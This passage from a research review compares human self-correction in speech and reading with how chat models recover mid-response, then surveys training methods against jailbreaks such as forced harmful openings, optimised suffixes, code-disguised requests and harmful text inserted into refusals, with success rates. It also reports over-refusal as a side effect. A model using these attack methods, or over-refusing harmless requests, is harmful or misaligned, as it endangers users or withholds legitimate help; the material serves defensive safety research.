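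Hickok's hierarchical state feedback control model adds an internal check. Choosing a word activates both its expected sound and a plan for the movements needed to say it. A correct plan suppresses the expected sound. If the speaker has selected the wrong plan, the expected sound stays active, which signals an error before any movement begins. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's own voice during speech than to a recording of it, which is compatible with this model.

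Predictions of this kind are well suited to checking sounds, but less clearly suited to checking meaning or grammar. Nozari points out that the comparison requires two separate representations, one for production and one for perception. There is evidence of such pairs for sounds, but she knows of none for word choice or sentence structure.

For this reason, Nozari doubts that any single mechanism can do all the monitoring. Forward models could adjust movements, conflict could signal a poor word choice, and speakers could listen deliberately to catch sentences the audience would misunderstand. This fits the patients who monitor sound and meaning unequally well, and the speakers who detect errors despite loud noise. But a theory with several mechanisms can accommodate almost any pattern of results unless it specifies which mechanism should catch which error. Gauvin and Hartsuiker prefer a single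 explanation based on conflict, which they extend to listening and repair.

Researchers agree more widely that the sound of a word matters. In *Halting in single word production*, people began to name a picture and tried to stop when they heard or saw a different word. Their ability to stop depended on how similar the two words sounded. However, the experiment tested deliberate stopping in response to an outside signal, and people may catch their own mistakes differently.

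### Slips that people avoid saying

A speaker who catches an error early enough could suppress it without anyone noticing. Psychologists look for such cases with a procedure called SLIP, which makes people likely to swap the first sounds of two words. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* gives an example in which people silently read "barred dorm" and "bought dog", and then have to say "darn bore" aloud. Some people say "barn door" instead, because the earlier pairs began with "b" and then "d".

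Motley, Camden and Baars chose some of the word pairs so that an exchange would produce a taboo expression. People made fewer exchanges on these pairs than on neutral ones. Their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, also rose more on the taboo pairs, even when they said the words correctly. The researchers concluded that people had formed the taboo slip in inner speech and suppressed it before saying it.

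This interpretation is plausible, but the skin response doesn't prove it. A taboo word may become active enough to cause a reaction without becoming part of the speaker's plan. People may also have noticed that some pairs were risky and taken more care over them, which would have prevented slips from forming.

Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, repeated the procedure in German with 32 students while recording electrical activity from their scalps. Each student had to say 152 pairs that could produce a taboo slip and 152 that could produce a neutral one. Slips occurred on 0.43% of the taboo pairs and 0.91% of the neutral pairs, or only about 21 and 44 slips in total. The difference was statistically significant. Most earlier experiments also found fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, although one that the researchers cite found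 more.

The recordings showed a negative voltage over the front of the head from about 500 ms after the word pair appeared. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues associate this signal with conflict between two speech plans. It was stronger for the taboo pairs, mainly between 600 and 800 ms, but the overall difference across six electrodes was not statistically significant. When the researchers tested the electrodes separately, only one showed a clear difference. The result is consistent with Motley's interpretation but is only weak evidence for it.

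Brain scans also provide indirect evidence. In a study that Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe, word pairs that could produce a taboo slip led to more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area associated with holding back actions. Hansen, McMahon and de Zubicaray (2019), in *The neurobiology of taboo language processing*, asked people to name pictures while ignoring a written word, a task that did not encourage them to exchange sounds. Taboo words still slowed them down more than neutral ones and increased activity in several regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex. Some of the activity in the slip experiments may therefore reflect the attention that taboo words attract rather than the suppression of a slip.

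Researchers have also used hidden editing to explain why sound errors form real words more often than chance would predict. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) describe the idea that speakers check each planned item and reject it if it is not a word. The preference for real words disappears when the surrounding material consists of nonsense words, which suggests that people can adjust the check to the situation. But the preference could also arise without any editing. In the network that Nozari, Dell and Schwartz used, active sounds strengthen the words that contain them, which would favour slips that form real words. This explains less clearly why the preference disappears among nonsense words.

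Nooteboom and Quené's tongue-twister experiments suggest that people rarely repair an error completely before speaking. A person who detects an error in inner speech still needs time to stop, and by then has usually begun to say the wrong word. If people often stopped in time, the measured intervals between the start of an error and the moment the speaker stops would be what remained of a distribution truncated at zero, and many would be just above zero. The researchers found few such short intervals, so they inferred that speakers had repaired few errors before speaking.

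The taboo experiments do not necessarily contradict this, because the speakers in them had more time. In the German study, each word pair was on the screen for 1.2 seconds before the signal to speak, and the possible sign of conflict appeared well within that time. People repeating a tongue twister at speed have no such pause. Speakers may therefore be able to suppress a slip while waiting to speak, but in rapid speech they will usually have started the wrong word before they can stop.

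## Revising an early commitment in readers, language software and chat models

Readers, like speakers, start work on a sentence before they know how it will end. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first think the man was hunting the deer. Then they reach "ran", which needs "the deer" as its subject, so the man must have been hunting something the sentence doesn't name. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening misleads the reader.

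A reader who misinterprets a sentence has no spoken words to take back and only has to change the interpretation. Garden-path sentences can therefore test whether people fully discard an early commitment when they are free to do so.

### Misreadings that survive correction

Readers often don't revise an early misreading. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001), 36 students read garden-path sentences at their own pace and answered questions such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The sentences did not state that Bill had, so "yes" counted as a mistake. The table gives the percentage of mistakes for three kinds of sentence, each in a short version and a longer one that described the deer as "the deer that was brown and graceful".

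| Sentence | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 29 | 44 |
| While Bill hunted the deer paced in the zoo. | 11 | 31 |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods. | 11 | 16 |

The students were also confident in their wrong answers about the woods sentences, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, about the same as for correct answers.

Some of the mistakes were probably common-sense guesses, since a man who hunts near a deer may well be hunting it. The pheasant sentences have no garden path, so they can be used to estimate how common such guesses are. That estimate may be too low, because a reader who knows that Bill hunted a pheasant has a reason to answer "no". In later experiments, the researchers prevented the garden path with a comma or a different order of clauses, and this also affected how often people gave the wrong answer.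 That is better evidence that the misreading itself causes many of the mistakes.

Christianson and colleagues conclude that readers often stop revising once they have a good enough interpretation. The zoo sentences fit this idea, since people rarely hunt in zoos and readers of the short version made no more mistakes than readers of the pheasant sentence. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) instead attribute the problem to competition between sentence structures in the reader's mind.

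On either account, readers can correct a misreading well enough to continue and still retain part of it. Someone who reads a false statement in a chat response and then its correction might likewise retain part of the false statement, although these experiments tested only misread grammar.

### Whether a misreading hardens with time

The longer sentences in the table caused more mistakes, which suggests that people find a misreading harder to undo the longer they hold it. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) had earlier found a similar effect when people judged whether sentences were grammatical. Participants accepted "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated" 69% of the time, but only 18% of the time when "that the city bordered" followed "the town". Acceptance of comparable sentences without a garden path fell only from 82% to 64%. The position of the added words mattered more than their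 number. Adjectives before the misread noun did little harm, but phrases after it, which delay the word that exposes the mistake, made recovery much harder.

Tabor and Hutchins (2004) call this a digging-in effect in *Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing*. They timed 48 students as they read sentences such as "As the author wrote the book grew", with or without "describing Babylon" after "the book". The extra words slowed reading of "grew" more in these sentences than in versions without a garden path. In their computer model, each link between two words strengthens in proportion to its current strength, so a wrong link between "wrote" and "book" keeps getting stronger until "grew" arrives and competes with it.

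If time alone strengthens a misreading, a pause should have the same effect as extra words. Tabor and Hutchins cite an experiment by Bailey and Ferreira that used the sentence "Sandra bumped into the busboy and the waiter told her to be careful". Listeners may at first think that Sandra bumped into both men. They accepted the sentence 93% of the time when the speaker said "uh uh" just before "waiter", and 78% of the time when the speaker said it just after. But a hesitation can also suggest that a new clause is about to start, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

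Levy, Reali and Griffiths, in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*, offer an explanation based on limited memory. Their model, a particle filter, represents a reader's uncertainty with a fixed number of guesses, called particles, about the sentence's structure. After each word, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the word well, then draws a new set at random from the old one, so some guesses can be drawn several times and others can disappear.

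Suppose the model has ten guesses, two of them correct, and the next few words favour neither reading. The chance that it has lost both correct guesses is 11% after one word and 24% after two, and no later draw can bring them back. A longer ambiguous passage therefore gives the model more chances to lose the right reading, even though nothing in the passage counts against that reading. With 100 guesses, 20 of them correct, the chance of losing all 20 after one word is about one in five billion.

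The researchers tried the model on "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped", which means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped. With 20 particles, 83% of runs still had a workable structure at "kitchen", but only 17% did at "tripped". The researchers also asked 32 people to rate the difficulty of other garden-path sentences. Long ambiguous sentences were the hardest, as the model predicted. For sentences like the one about the deer, though, there was only weak evidence that length added more difficulty to ambiguous sentences than to unambiguous ones.

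Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* that a longer ambiguous passage can make the revealing word harder even for readers who don't lose the right structure completely. They measure difficulty by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. In one example, the word has a probability of 0.5 under the correct structure and 0.004 under the wrong one, and the context gives the correct structure a 20% chance. A reader who weighs both structures exactly gives the word a probability of about 0.10, or 3.3 bits of surprisal. If repeated draws leave every reader with a single structure, one reader in five has a surprisal of 1 bit and the others have about 8, for an average of 6.6. When the context gives the correct structure an 80% chance, repeated draws raise the average only from 1.3 to 2.4 bits. Repeated draws therefore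 add the most difficulty when the context favors the wrong structure.

It is less clear that people behave like this while they read. The same two researchers looked for the effect in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026). In one experiment, 167 people built each sentence by choosing between two possible next words. In the other, 225 people pressed a button to reveal one word at a time. Garden paths slowed people down in both, by about 450 ms in the word-choice task, but a longer ambiguous passage did not reliably add to the delay. When the word that resolved the ambiguity came mid-sentence, longer passages tended to shorten the delay slightly. They tended to lengthen it only when that word came at the end of the sentence.

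Tabor and Hutchins had tested only the last words of sentences. Readers spend extra time there making sense of the whole sentence, and Tabor and Hutchins acknowledged in their 2004 paper that this might explain the result. The new experiments are not conclusive either, since they cover only one kind of garden path and the difference between middle and final positions fell just short of statistical significance. Length may also affect what people end up believing without slowing them when they discover the mistake. Christianson and colleagues measured the final belief and found a large effect.

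Human readers therefore don't always find a commitment harder to revise as it gets longer. The pattern isn't clear in chat models either, since two models in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues recovered more often once the harmful opening passed a certain length.

The particle filter is also a poor explanation for any hardening that occurs in chat models. A reader simulated by the filter can permanently lose the right structure, but a chat model can still refuse after any text. If refusal becomes less likely as the harmful text grows, the cause must be what the model has learned to predict after such text.

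### Software that can take back a guess

Engineers faced a similar problem when they built dialogue systems that respond before the user has finished speaking. These systems have to guess from partial input, and some guesses will be wrong. *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes such a system as a network of modules that pass small units of information to one another. A module can add a unit, revoke one it added earlier, or commit to one, which guarantees that the module will never revoke it.

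Each unit carries a record of the units it was built from, so a module can find everything that depends on a bad guess. Suppose a user dictates the number forty to a system with a speech recogniser and a second module that turns words into numbers. The recogniser commits after two seconds of silence, as in a number-dictation system that Schlangen and Skantze built.

| What happens | Speech recogniser | Number module |
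|---|---|---|
| The sound so far matches "four" | Adds "four" | Adds 4, built from "four" |
| More sound makes "forty" a better match | Revokes "four" and adds "forty" | Revokes 4 and adds 40 |
| The user is silent for two seconds | Commits to "forty" | Can commit to 40 |

Because units are added early, the number module can start processing before the silence. This let the dictation system react in about 200 ms, while a typical system needed at least 750 ms. However, some of the early processing is wasted.

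Suppose the system had already replied "Four?" aloud when the recogniser revoked "four". It can revoke the number but not the reply, because the user has heard it and the system is now committed to it. Schlangen and Skantze propose that the system then correct itself, for instance by saying "Sorry, forty?" They also planned to use the same operations to model the hesitations and repairs that Levelt described in people, who likewise can correct what they have said aloud but not revoke it.

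### What it costs to revise

A system that keeps changing its output is hard to use, because every change can force other modules to redo their work. This instability can be measured by edit overhead, the proportion of edits that were unnecessary. For example, software that labels each word with its part of speech may label "alert" as a noun when it has read only "the alert", then change the label to an adjective when it reads "citizens". If the first label of each word counts as an edit, the software has made four edits when it needed only three, an edit overhead of 25%.

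Waiting can prevent such changes. If the software holds back each label until it has seen the next word, it never calls "alert" a noun, but every label comes one word late. *Towards Incremental Transformers* (2021) reports tests of such delays on a model that reads from left to right. On a test of finding names in text, the score for the model's final labels rose from 67.5 without a delay to 78.5 with a delay of one word and 82.5 with two. On a set of flight enquiries, the score rose from 96.1 to 96.7 and then fell to 94.6. Most of the benefit can come from the first word or two of delay, and a longer delay sometimes lowers the score.

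The alternative is to answer at once and revise later. Standard Transformers for labelling text expect a complete sentence, but a developer can rerun one from the beginning each time a word arrives, which is called restart-incremental processing. For a ten-word sentence, the model then processes 55 words instead of 10. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2023) cites results in which only about a quarter of the repeated runs changed any earlier label.

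A model can instead learn when a revision is worthwhile. In *TAPIR* (Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen, 2023), a fast network labels each new word, and a controller decides whether to keep the existing labels or have a Transformer recompute them all. The system ran about 4.5 times as fast as the restart-incremental version, and its final labels were only slightly less accurate. Developers can set how readily the controller triggers a revision. Fewer revisions made the output more stable but left more mistakes in the final labels.

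Training the controller required examples of when to revise, which ordinary labelled text doesn't contain. Kahardipraja and colleagues created them by running another model on each sentence one word at a time and recording when its earlier labels changed. Depending on the task, between 10% and 31% of the steps in the training data required a revision. By contrast, typical safety training very rarely includes a response that starts harmfully and then corrects itself.

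Madureira and colleagues add that the number of revisions is a poor measure of their quality. They distinguish edits that correct a wrong label, edits that replace it with another wrong label, and edits that change a correct label to a wrong one. A chat model that changes course can likewise replace one harmful passage with another, or break off a harmless answer.

### Speakers, software and chat models compared

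In these terms, a basic chat model, one that answers directly and has no outside filter, can only add tokens. It cannot revoke a token, so it commits to each one as soon as it samples it. The commitment to the reader comes later if the service delays displaying the text. The table compares such a model with human speakers and with the kind of dialogue software that Schlangen and Skantze describe.

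| | Speakers | Dialogue software | Basic chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before output | Can check planned words, if there is time | Can wait for more input | Has no separate step that rejects a token |
| Check during output | Notice errors as they speak | Reconsiders earlier guesses as input arrives | Takes earlier text into account at every token, but may not act on signs of harm |
| Stopping partway through a unit | Can break off within a word | Can revoke any uncommitted unit | Can change course at any token, but often finishes the sentence |
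| Rejected material | Stays in the listener's memory, but the correction replaces it in the conversation | Disappears, along with everything built from it | Stays in the context and can affect later tokens |
| Adversary | Seldom present | Seldom present | Often present |

A speaker who notices a problem in a planned word can withhold it. Kwon's probes showed that a chat model can also have information about harm before it starts to write. But the basic model has no dedicated mechanism for withholding a token, so this information can affect what it writes only by changing the next-token probabilities.

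Chat models should be good at checking their output as they produce it, because a transformer can draw on every earlier token in its context each time it writes a new one, whereas a speaker's memory of the exact words fades. Their weakness is in responding to a problem once they detect it. Speakers who notice an error usually act on it, and the dictation software automatically revokes a unit when its basis disappears. A chat model that detects harm has only a tendency to refuse, which may be too weak to interrupt a sentence.

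The clearest difference may be what happens to rejected material. When a speaker says "go left, uh, right", the listener knows which word to drop. The software does better because it records which later units depended on the mistake. A chat model's context contains no such record. The model may have learned to treat the text before a refusal as withdrawn, but its design doesn't guarantee this. In the insertion experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a few harmful tokens often disrupted a refusal.

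Self-correction has to be more reliable against an adversary than in ordinary conversation. Speakers leave many errors uncorrected, but conversation still works because most of these errors do little harm and the listener can ask for clarification. Psychologists provoke slips on purpose, but they don't keep searching for words that will make one particular speaker fail, as people attacking a chat model can. Even a model that recovered from 96% of harmful openings would more likely than not fail at least once in 20 independent attempts, and an attacker who can choose the opening will often do better.

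### Is a refusal more like correcting an error or an unsuitable word?

The speakers in Levelt's study were more likely to stop partway through a word when it was wrong than when it was merely imprecise or ambiguous. A model might be expected to stop abruptly if refusing is like correcting a wrong word, but if it is more like replacing an unsuitable one, a model that finishes its phrase first is doing roughly what people do.

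Refusing partway through a harmful answer differs from correcting unsuitable wording, because a speaker who replaces "spot" with "disc" still wants to convey the same message, while a model that refuses gives it up. This is true even though a harmful answer can be accurate, fluent and exactly what the user asked for, which makes it look more like a case of unsuitable wording. Levelt's speakers hardly ever gave up their message, so the recordings contain little evidence about the human behaviour that a mid-response refusal resembles most.

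The answer also depends on how the bad start came about. A prefill places an agreeable opening at the start of a response that the model would normally have begun with a refusal. This resembles a slip of the tongue, because the words differ from what the model would almost always have written. The puzzle that hid a dangerous word from Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to a garden path. The model started its answer before it had connected the parts of the request, so there was no earlier decision to refuse for its first words to contradict.

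Even when people and models both finish a phrase, they may do so for different reasons. In Levelt's account, speakers finish a correct word for the listener's sake, whereas a chat model probably finishes its sentence because nearly all the sentences in its training data are complete. Finishing the word "spot" does almost no harm, but the rest of a sentence of harmful instructions may be the part that does the damage. Developers therefore have no reason to copy this human habit, and they don't always have to accept it, since Kim and colleagues have trained models to refuse mid-sentence.

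To test whether models make any such distinction, researchers could place either a factual error or a harmful detail at the same grammatical position in otherwise similar responses, and count how many tokens the model writes before it changes course. If it breaks off sooner after the factual error, it resembles Levelt's speakers in this respect. If the delay is the same, the model doesn't make the human distinction, and sentence structure more likely explains where it stops.

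### What carries over to chat models

Some lessons from dialogue software apply to chat models whether or not the models resemble people. A service that holds back the last few words of a response can discard them before the user sees them, though this adds a short delay. If it removes a harmful passage, it should also remove any later text the model based on that passage, and it should delete both from the model's context as well as from the screen. A model that is supposed to change course needs training examples that show when to do so. Tests of such a model should count both the harmful answers it stops and the harmless ones it abandons, since a model could improve on either count by getting worse on the other.

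The evidence from speakers and readers shows only that a system can produce language in order, be unable to erase what it has produced, and still correct itself often, so writing in order doesn't make recovery impossible. It doesn't show that the human method would work in a chat model, or that a model's activations are a kind of inner speech.

Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Levelt's speakers tended to stop at the ends of phrases, apparently because they noticed more problems there. Claude 3.5 Haiku also changed course at the end of a sentence, but its features for harmful requests were active well before then. Noticing problems earlier would help the speakers stop sooner, but the model needs a stronger connection between detecting a harmful request and stopping.

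Researchers on these systems borrow from psychology, mostly for particular mechanisms. For instance, Kahardipraja and colleagues compare the Transformer that recomputes all the labels to a 1982 hypothesis that readers return to the start of a sentence when they discover a misreading. There is also direct evidence that people and language models read differently. In their experiments on digging-in, Maina-Kilaas and Levy used the surprisal of 16 language models to predict human response times. In the word-choice task, the predictions were accurate for ordinary words, but people took on average about 470 ms longer than predicted at the word that exposed a garden path. Revising a wrong interpretation seems to take people extra time that next-word probabilities don't capture.

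One experiment would show more directly where the comparison with people fails. It would add harmless words to a harmful opening, making the opening longer but no more harmful. If models recovered just as often, length alone would not commit them, and any drop in recovery after longer harmful openings would have to come from their content. The experiment would need to test the middle and end of sentences separately, since the effect in readers may exist only at the end.

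In the other experiment, researchers would wait until a model had started to refuse, delete the harmful text from the context in half of the cases, and compare how often the model later returned to the harmful answer with and without the deletion. If deletion made no difference, the harmful text would matter less than the comparison with dialogue software implies, and leaving it in place after a refusal would be about as safe as removing it, except for what the user has already read.

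## Training models to refuse partway through a response

Leaving harmful text in the context matters less if the model reliably stops adding to it. Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no practice at stopping, so several research groups have tried to train models to do it. Most write the beginning of a harmful response themselves and train the model to refuse from there. They differ in where they put the harmful text and how they reward the model for stopping.

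### Refusals after a bad opening

Qi and colleagues illustrate the gap in ordinary training with an extreme case. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, but each later token still has a probability of 1 once the first appears. The whole answer then has a probability of 0, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest.

Their remedy uses "safety recovery examples", each made from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely to come next. Training minimises

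α × E[−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over the training examples. The second term covers harmless requests x′ paired with the original model's own answers y′, which discourages the model from changing how it answers them. The researchers set α to 0.2. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss leaves out the harmful tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

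In the training examples, the refusal can begin in the middle of a harmful sentence, without a transition such as "However". The resulting text is incoherent, but the incoherence may help the model learn, because "I cannot" is very improbable at that point and improbable tokens produce large gradients. The examples also train the model to refuse mid-sentence, which Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never did once it had begun to give harmful details.

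Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of these examples, together with the harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on their 330 harmful instructions.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
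| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

An optimised suffix is a string that a search program adds to the request, usually to make an agreeable opening more likely. The improvement against these suffixes is therefore partly more evidence that the trained model can recover from bad openings. The same training raised the KL divergence from the base model at later positions in a harmful answer.

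### A lesson at every token

Each recovery example contains only one switch from harm to refusal. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), Yuan and colleagues add a second term to the loss so that the model practises the switch at every position:

−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − ∑ₜ log p("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first term is much like the one that Qi and colleagues use, with k drawn at random from the whole length of the harmful answer. The second term trains the model to give "sorry" a high probability as the next token at every point in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains the model to stop at 200 different points.

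The researchers had found that existing models rarely refused partway through a response. Across 800 attempts with six kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a refusal phrase within its first five tokens 478 times and later in the response only twice. To test their method, they trained the base version of Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful requests. People judged the responses, and the table gives the attack success rates for each part of the method.

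| Attack | Ordinary refusals | First term only | Second term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request presented as plain text to continue | 95 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 86 | 88 | 28 | 21.5 |
| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 76 | 78 | 36 | 24 |

The first term worked well against the plain-text attack but not against the other two. In the coding task, the harmful request emerges only as the model completes the code, so the model may have no reason to refuse until well into its response. Training the model to refuse at every position helped much more. Yuan and colleagues also used DPO to train on the same safe and harmful responses, but this did not reduce the success of the coding attack, so access to harmful examples alone cannot explain the improvement.

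A refusal is of little use if it comes after the harmful instructions. But when the researchers counted any harmful step as a failure, the results hardly changed, because the model had nearly always refused before giving one.

### Preferring early corrections to late ones

Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark measures how often models recover, also created data for preference training. They started with 50,000 harmful requests and answers, and cut each answer at punctuation marks about one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. After each cut, they added a phrase that starts a correction, chosen at random from a list, and had Llama2-Chat 7B write the rest.

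Each request had six responses, made up of four corrected responses, the full harmful answer and an entirely safe response. The safe response ranked highest, followed by the corrected ones from earliest to latest correction, then the full harmful answer. Six responses form 15 pairs, so the 50,000 requests give 750,000 pairs.

Ten of the 15 pairs do not include the entirely safe response. The two responses in such a pair are identical up to the earlier cut. DPO compares their log probabilities, so the identical tokens cancel out and training doesn't directly reward the model for writing the harmful opening. To lower the loss, the model has to make the correction more likely, relative to further harm, at the point where the two responses diverge. When one response is harmful throughout and the other is a plain refusal, the model can lower the loss by changing only its first words.

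Xu and colleagues report that Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B became better at correcting themselves and more resistant to four kinds of jailbreak, without losing general ability. But because the training responses are all cut off at punctuation marks, the data may mainly teach models to correct themselves at the end of a clause or sentence. A model trained this way might still finish a long harmful sentence before stopping.

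### Harmful text inserted into a refusal

Lyu and colleagues used their insertion test, which puts a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, to check whether training on harmful openings also helps later in a response. They fine-tuned one version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals, a second on refusals that followed a 50-token harmful opening, and a third on refusals that followed a harmful passage of the same length inserted into an earlier refusal. Harmless instructions made up half of the training objective in each case.

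For the third version, a program looked for the insertion point from which the model was least likely to recover. It tried 32 random points in each refusal and gave each resulting text s a score:

Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

H is the average log probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for a short refusal, using whichever of four refusals the model finds most likely. If H is −1 and R is −3 at one point, the score is 2. If they are −1.5 and −2 at another, the score is 0.5. The program picks the first point, where the model favours further harm more strongly. Training then solves

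min E[−log p(r | s*)], where s* is the text with the highest Φ(s)

The minimum is over the model's weights. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the minimization contains a search for the worst case. As the weights change, the worst point can move, so the program searches again with the current model. In standard adversarial training, both steps use the same loss. Here the search uses the model's preference for harm over refusal as its measure, while the training step only makes the refusal more likely.

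The table gives the average attack success rates over three training runs.

| Harmful text in the test | Trained on ordinary refusals | Trained on bad openings | Trained on the worst insertion points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens inserted later | 76.6 | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| 50 tokens inserted later | 80.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 |
| 75 tokens inserted later | 83.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 |
| 100 tokens inserted later | 85.8 | 34.3 | 5.9 |
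| 25 tokens at the start | 75.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 50 tokens at the start | 80.4 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 75 tokens at the start | 81.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 100 tokens at the start | 84.3 | 20.9 | 21.2 |

Training on the worst insertion points was clearly better against passages inserted later in the response. Against bad openings, the differences between the two methods were small enough to come from variation between runs.

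The figures for ordinary refusals are far higher than the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues measured for bad openings before their training. One likely reason is that the insertion test counts any text without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. This affects all three versions, so the large differences between them are more reliable than the absolute rates.

It is unclear how much the search for the worst point contributes. None of the three versions was trained on randomly chosen insertion points without a search, so the improvement may come largely from training on the kind of position used in the test.

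Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models. Training on the worst points again did much better against inserted passages. Attack success rates were 2% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 18% to 35% after training on bad openings. On Gemma-2-9B, they were 0.3% to 7%, compared with 13% to 25%. Against bad openings, the two methods were about equal on Llama-3.1 for openings of up to 50 tokens, and training on the worst points did better on longer ones. On Gemma, training on the worst points did worse at every length, with success rates of 14% to 29%, compared with 7% to 23% after training on bad openings.

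They also tested four other attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on the worst points cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%. The other three attacks had rarely worked before, and training cut their success rates to 1% or less. They compared the trained model only with the original, so any additional safety training might have produced some of this improvement.

### Changing the order of the training data

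Kumar and colleagues extended the effect of safety training further into the response without using any examples of recovery. Their method, a form of curriculum learning, gives the model easy preference pairs before hard ones. To judge a pair's difficulty, they have the untrained model answer the request, then use a language-processing program to compare the answer's meaning with that of the pair's safe and harmful responses. A pair is easy if the answer is already much closer to the safe one.

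Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage gradually makes harder pairs available. About half of a stage's pairs are available after a quarter of its training steps, and all of them by the end.

After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference for DPO. The training signal fades as the model moves away from its reference, so updating the reference restores the signal. Consistent with this, the model's preference for safe responses jumped at the start of each new stage.

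The curriculum lowered the log probability of tokens 20 to 100 in known harmful responses by an average of 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. If the logarithms are natural, the curriculum made a typical token about 8,100 times less likely.

The effect on attacks was much smaller, probably because a model can give the same harmful content in other words. Harmful openings of 20 tokens still succeeded in 15% to 29% of cases, compared with 34% to 60% after standard DPO.

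The curriculum's advantage grew with model size. In single runs on three Qwen3 models, the curriculum lowered the rate of harmful responses to ordinary requests by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. Standard DPO had left the larger models less safe than the smaller ones.

### Penalising each further harmful token

Zhou and colleagues argue that forced openings work because they overwrite the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, using Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at the end of 100 requests of each kind. The probe was more than 98% accurate at that position, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on later tokens after a forced agreeable opening.

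This doesn't show that the information has disappeared. Activations at a new position may encode it differently, which can make a probe trained at another position fail. The model can also still use the prompt's activations, where Kwon's probes found strong signs of harm that a prefill cannot change. The researchers' remedy depends on such information surviving, since they train a second probe to recognise a harmful request even after an agreeable opening.

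The researchers' remedy, Causal GRPO, uses this second probe to score the model's writing. They train the probe to give similar outputs for the same request in different settings, such as alone, after an agreeable opening or with part of a harmful answer. This is meant to make the probe respond to the request's purpose rather than the wording around it.

The model then practises from forced bad starts. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several continuations of the same text. Training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For each token, the second probe measures a similarity cₜ between the current activations and the original harmful request. The total penalty is

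∑ₜ max(0, cₜ − τ)

where τ is a threshold, for which 0.2 worked best. If the similarity is 0.7 for every harmful token, each one costs 0.5. A model that turns back after 10 tokens loses 5 points, and one that continues for 100 loses 50. Stopping therefore improves the score even after harm has begun. A separate reward for the quality of the writing keeps the model from avoiding penalties by writing nothing.

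Before this training, forced openings succeeded 11% to 51% of the time against the four models tested. Afterward they never succeeded, but the training had included similar openings. Requests disguised as code had succeeded 75% to 96% of the time, and still succeeded about a quarter of the time after training.

### Over-refusal, ability and later training

A model trained to refuse at any point in a response may also refuse harmless requests. With the method of Yuan and colleagues, the refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. But those examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of borderline request.

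Small errors can also add up when a model has many chances to refuse. If a model had a 0.1% chance of wrongly breaking off at each token, it would interrupt about 26% of harmless 300-token answers. A training method that makes refusal more likely throughout a response therefore has to distinguish harmful from harmless text very accurately.

Kumar and colleagues found over-refusal rates of about 1% or less in all three of their models. By contrast, *Suan* (2026) reports that standard algorithms like DPO frequently cause over-refusal and loss of ability. It proposes an alternative that reduces both problems, but leaves tests against jailbreaks to future work.

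The measured losses of general ability are small:

- Recovery examples lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of wins against an older OpenAI model from 51.8% to 49.5%.
- Training at every token lowered the average score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on three tests from 89.3 to 87.0.
- The curriculum cost its three models 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge.
- Causal GRPO lowered no score by more than 1.6 points on tests of mathematics, coding and truthfulness, and raised several.

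These tests consist mainly of ordinary questions, so they reveal little about over-refusal.

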